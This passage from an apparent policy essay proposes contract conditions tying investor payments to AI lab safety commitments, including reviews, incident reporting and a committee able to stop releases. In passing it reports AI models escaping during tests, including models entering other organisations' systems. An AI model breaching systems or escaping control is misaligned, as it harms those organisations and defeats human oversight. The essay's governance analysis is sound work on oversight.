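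3. **Power to stop a model.** The laboratory keeps a safety committee that can stop a release. If it removes that power or overrides the committee, the investor owes no more money.

A reviewer with access to test records and staff could check the first condition. GovAI, a research organisation, has developed frameworks for third-party compliance reviews. Enforcement would be simple because the investor would still hold the money at stake, which would be $2 billion of a $10 billion tranche. A laboratory could evade the condition by choosing a friendly reviewer, so the two sides should agree on a list of reviewers when they sign. Vague rules are a harder problem, because a reviewer can rarely conclude that a laboratory broke a framework that requires only "appropriate" safeguards.

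The Hugging Face attack is a good test of the second condition. OpenAI's staff had suspicions on 27 June 2026, so the condition would have required the company to warn SoftBank Group by 30 June, the day before the July payment. SoftBank Group could then have withheld the money and asked why OpenAI had not stopped the tests.

However, incidents are hard to see from outside. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Calvello. A laboratory could also describe an escape as a routine technical fault. The contract would therefore need a penalty for incidents discovered later, such as a right for the investor to demand some of its money back. But if the contract required the laboratory to report every minor suspicion, the investor would receive so many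 reports that it might miss an important one.

The third condition is the easiest to check. OpenAI has already promised the attorneys general that its safety committee can stop releases, so the condition would add a financial penalty to an existing duty. OpenAI could still weaken the committee by giving it too few staff or appointing members who never object. A contract could set a minimum budget, but it could hardly require independent judgment. The condition should also cover models that a laboratory uses or tests internally, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

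Another weakness of all three conditions is that SoftBank Group might not want to enforce them. Withholding money could reduce the value of its stake, so it would be tempted to accept a poor explanation and pay. It could make that harder by placing the money with a third party, such as a bank, which would release it only after receiving the reviewer's confirmation. The contract could also require both companies to publish any waiver, but they could still agree to change both terms later.
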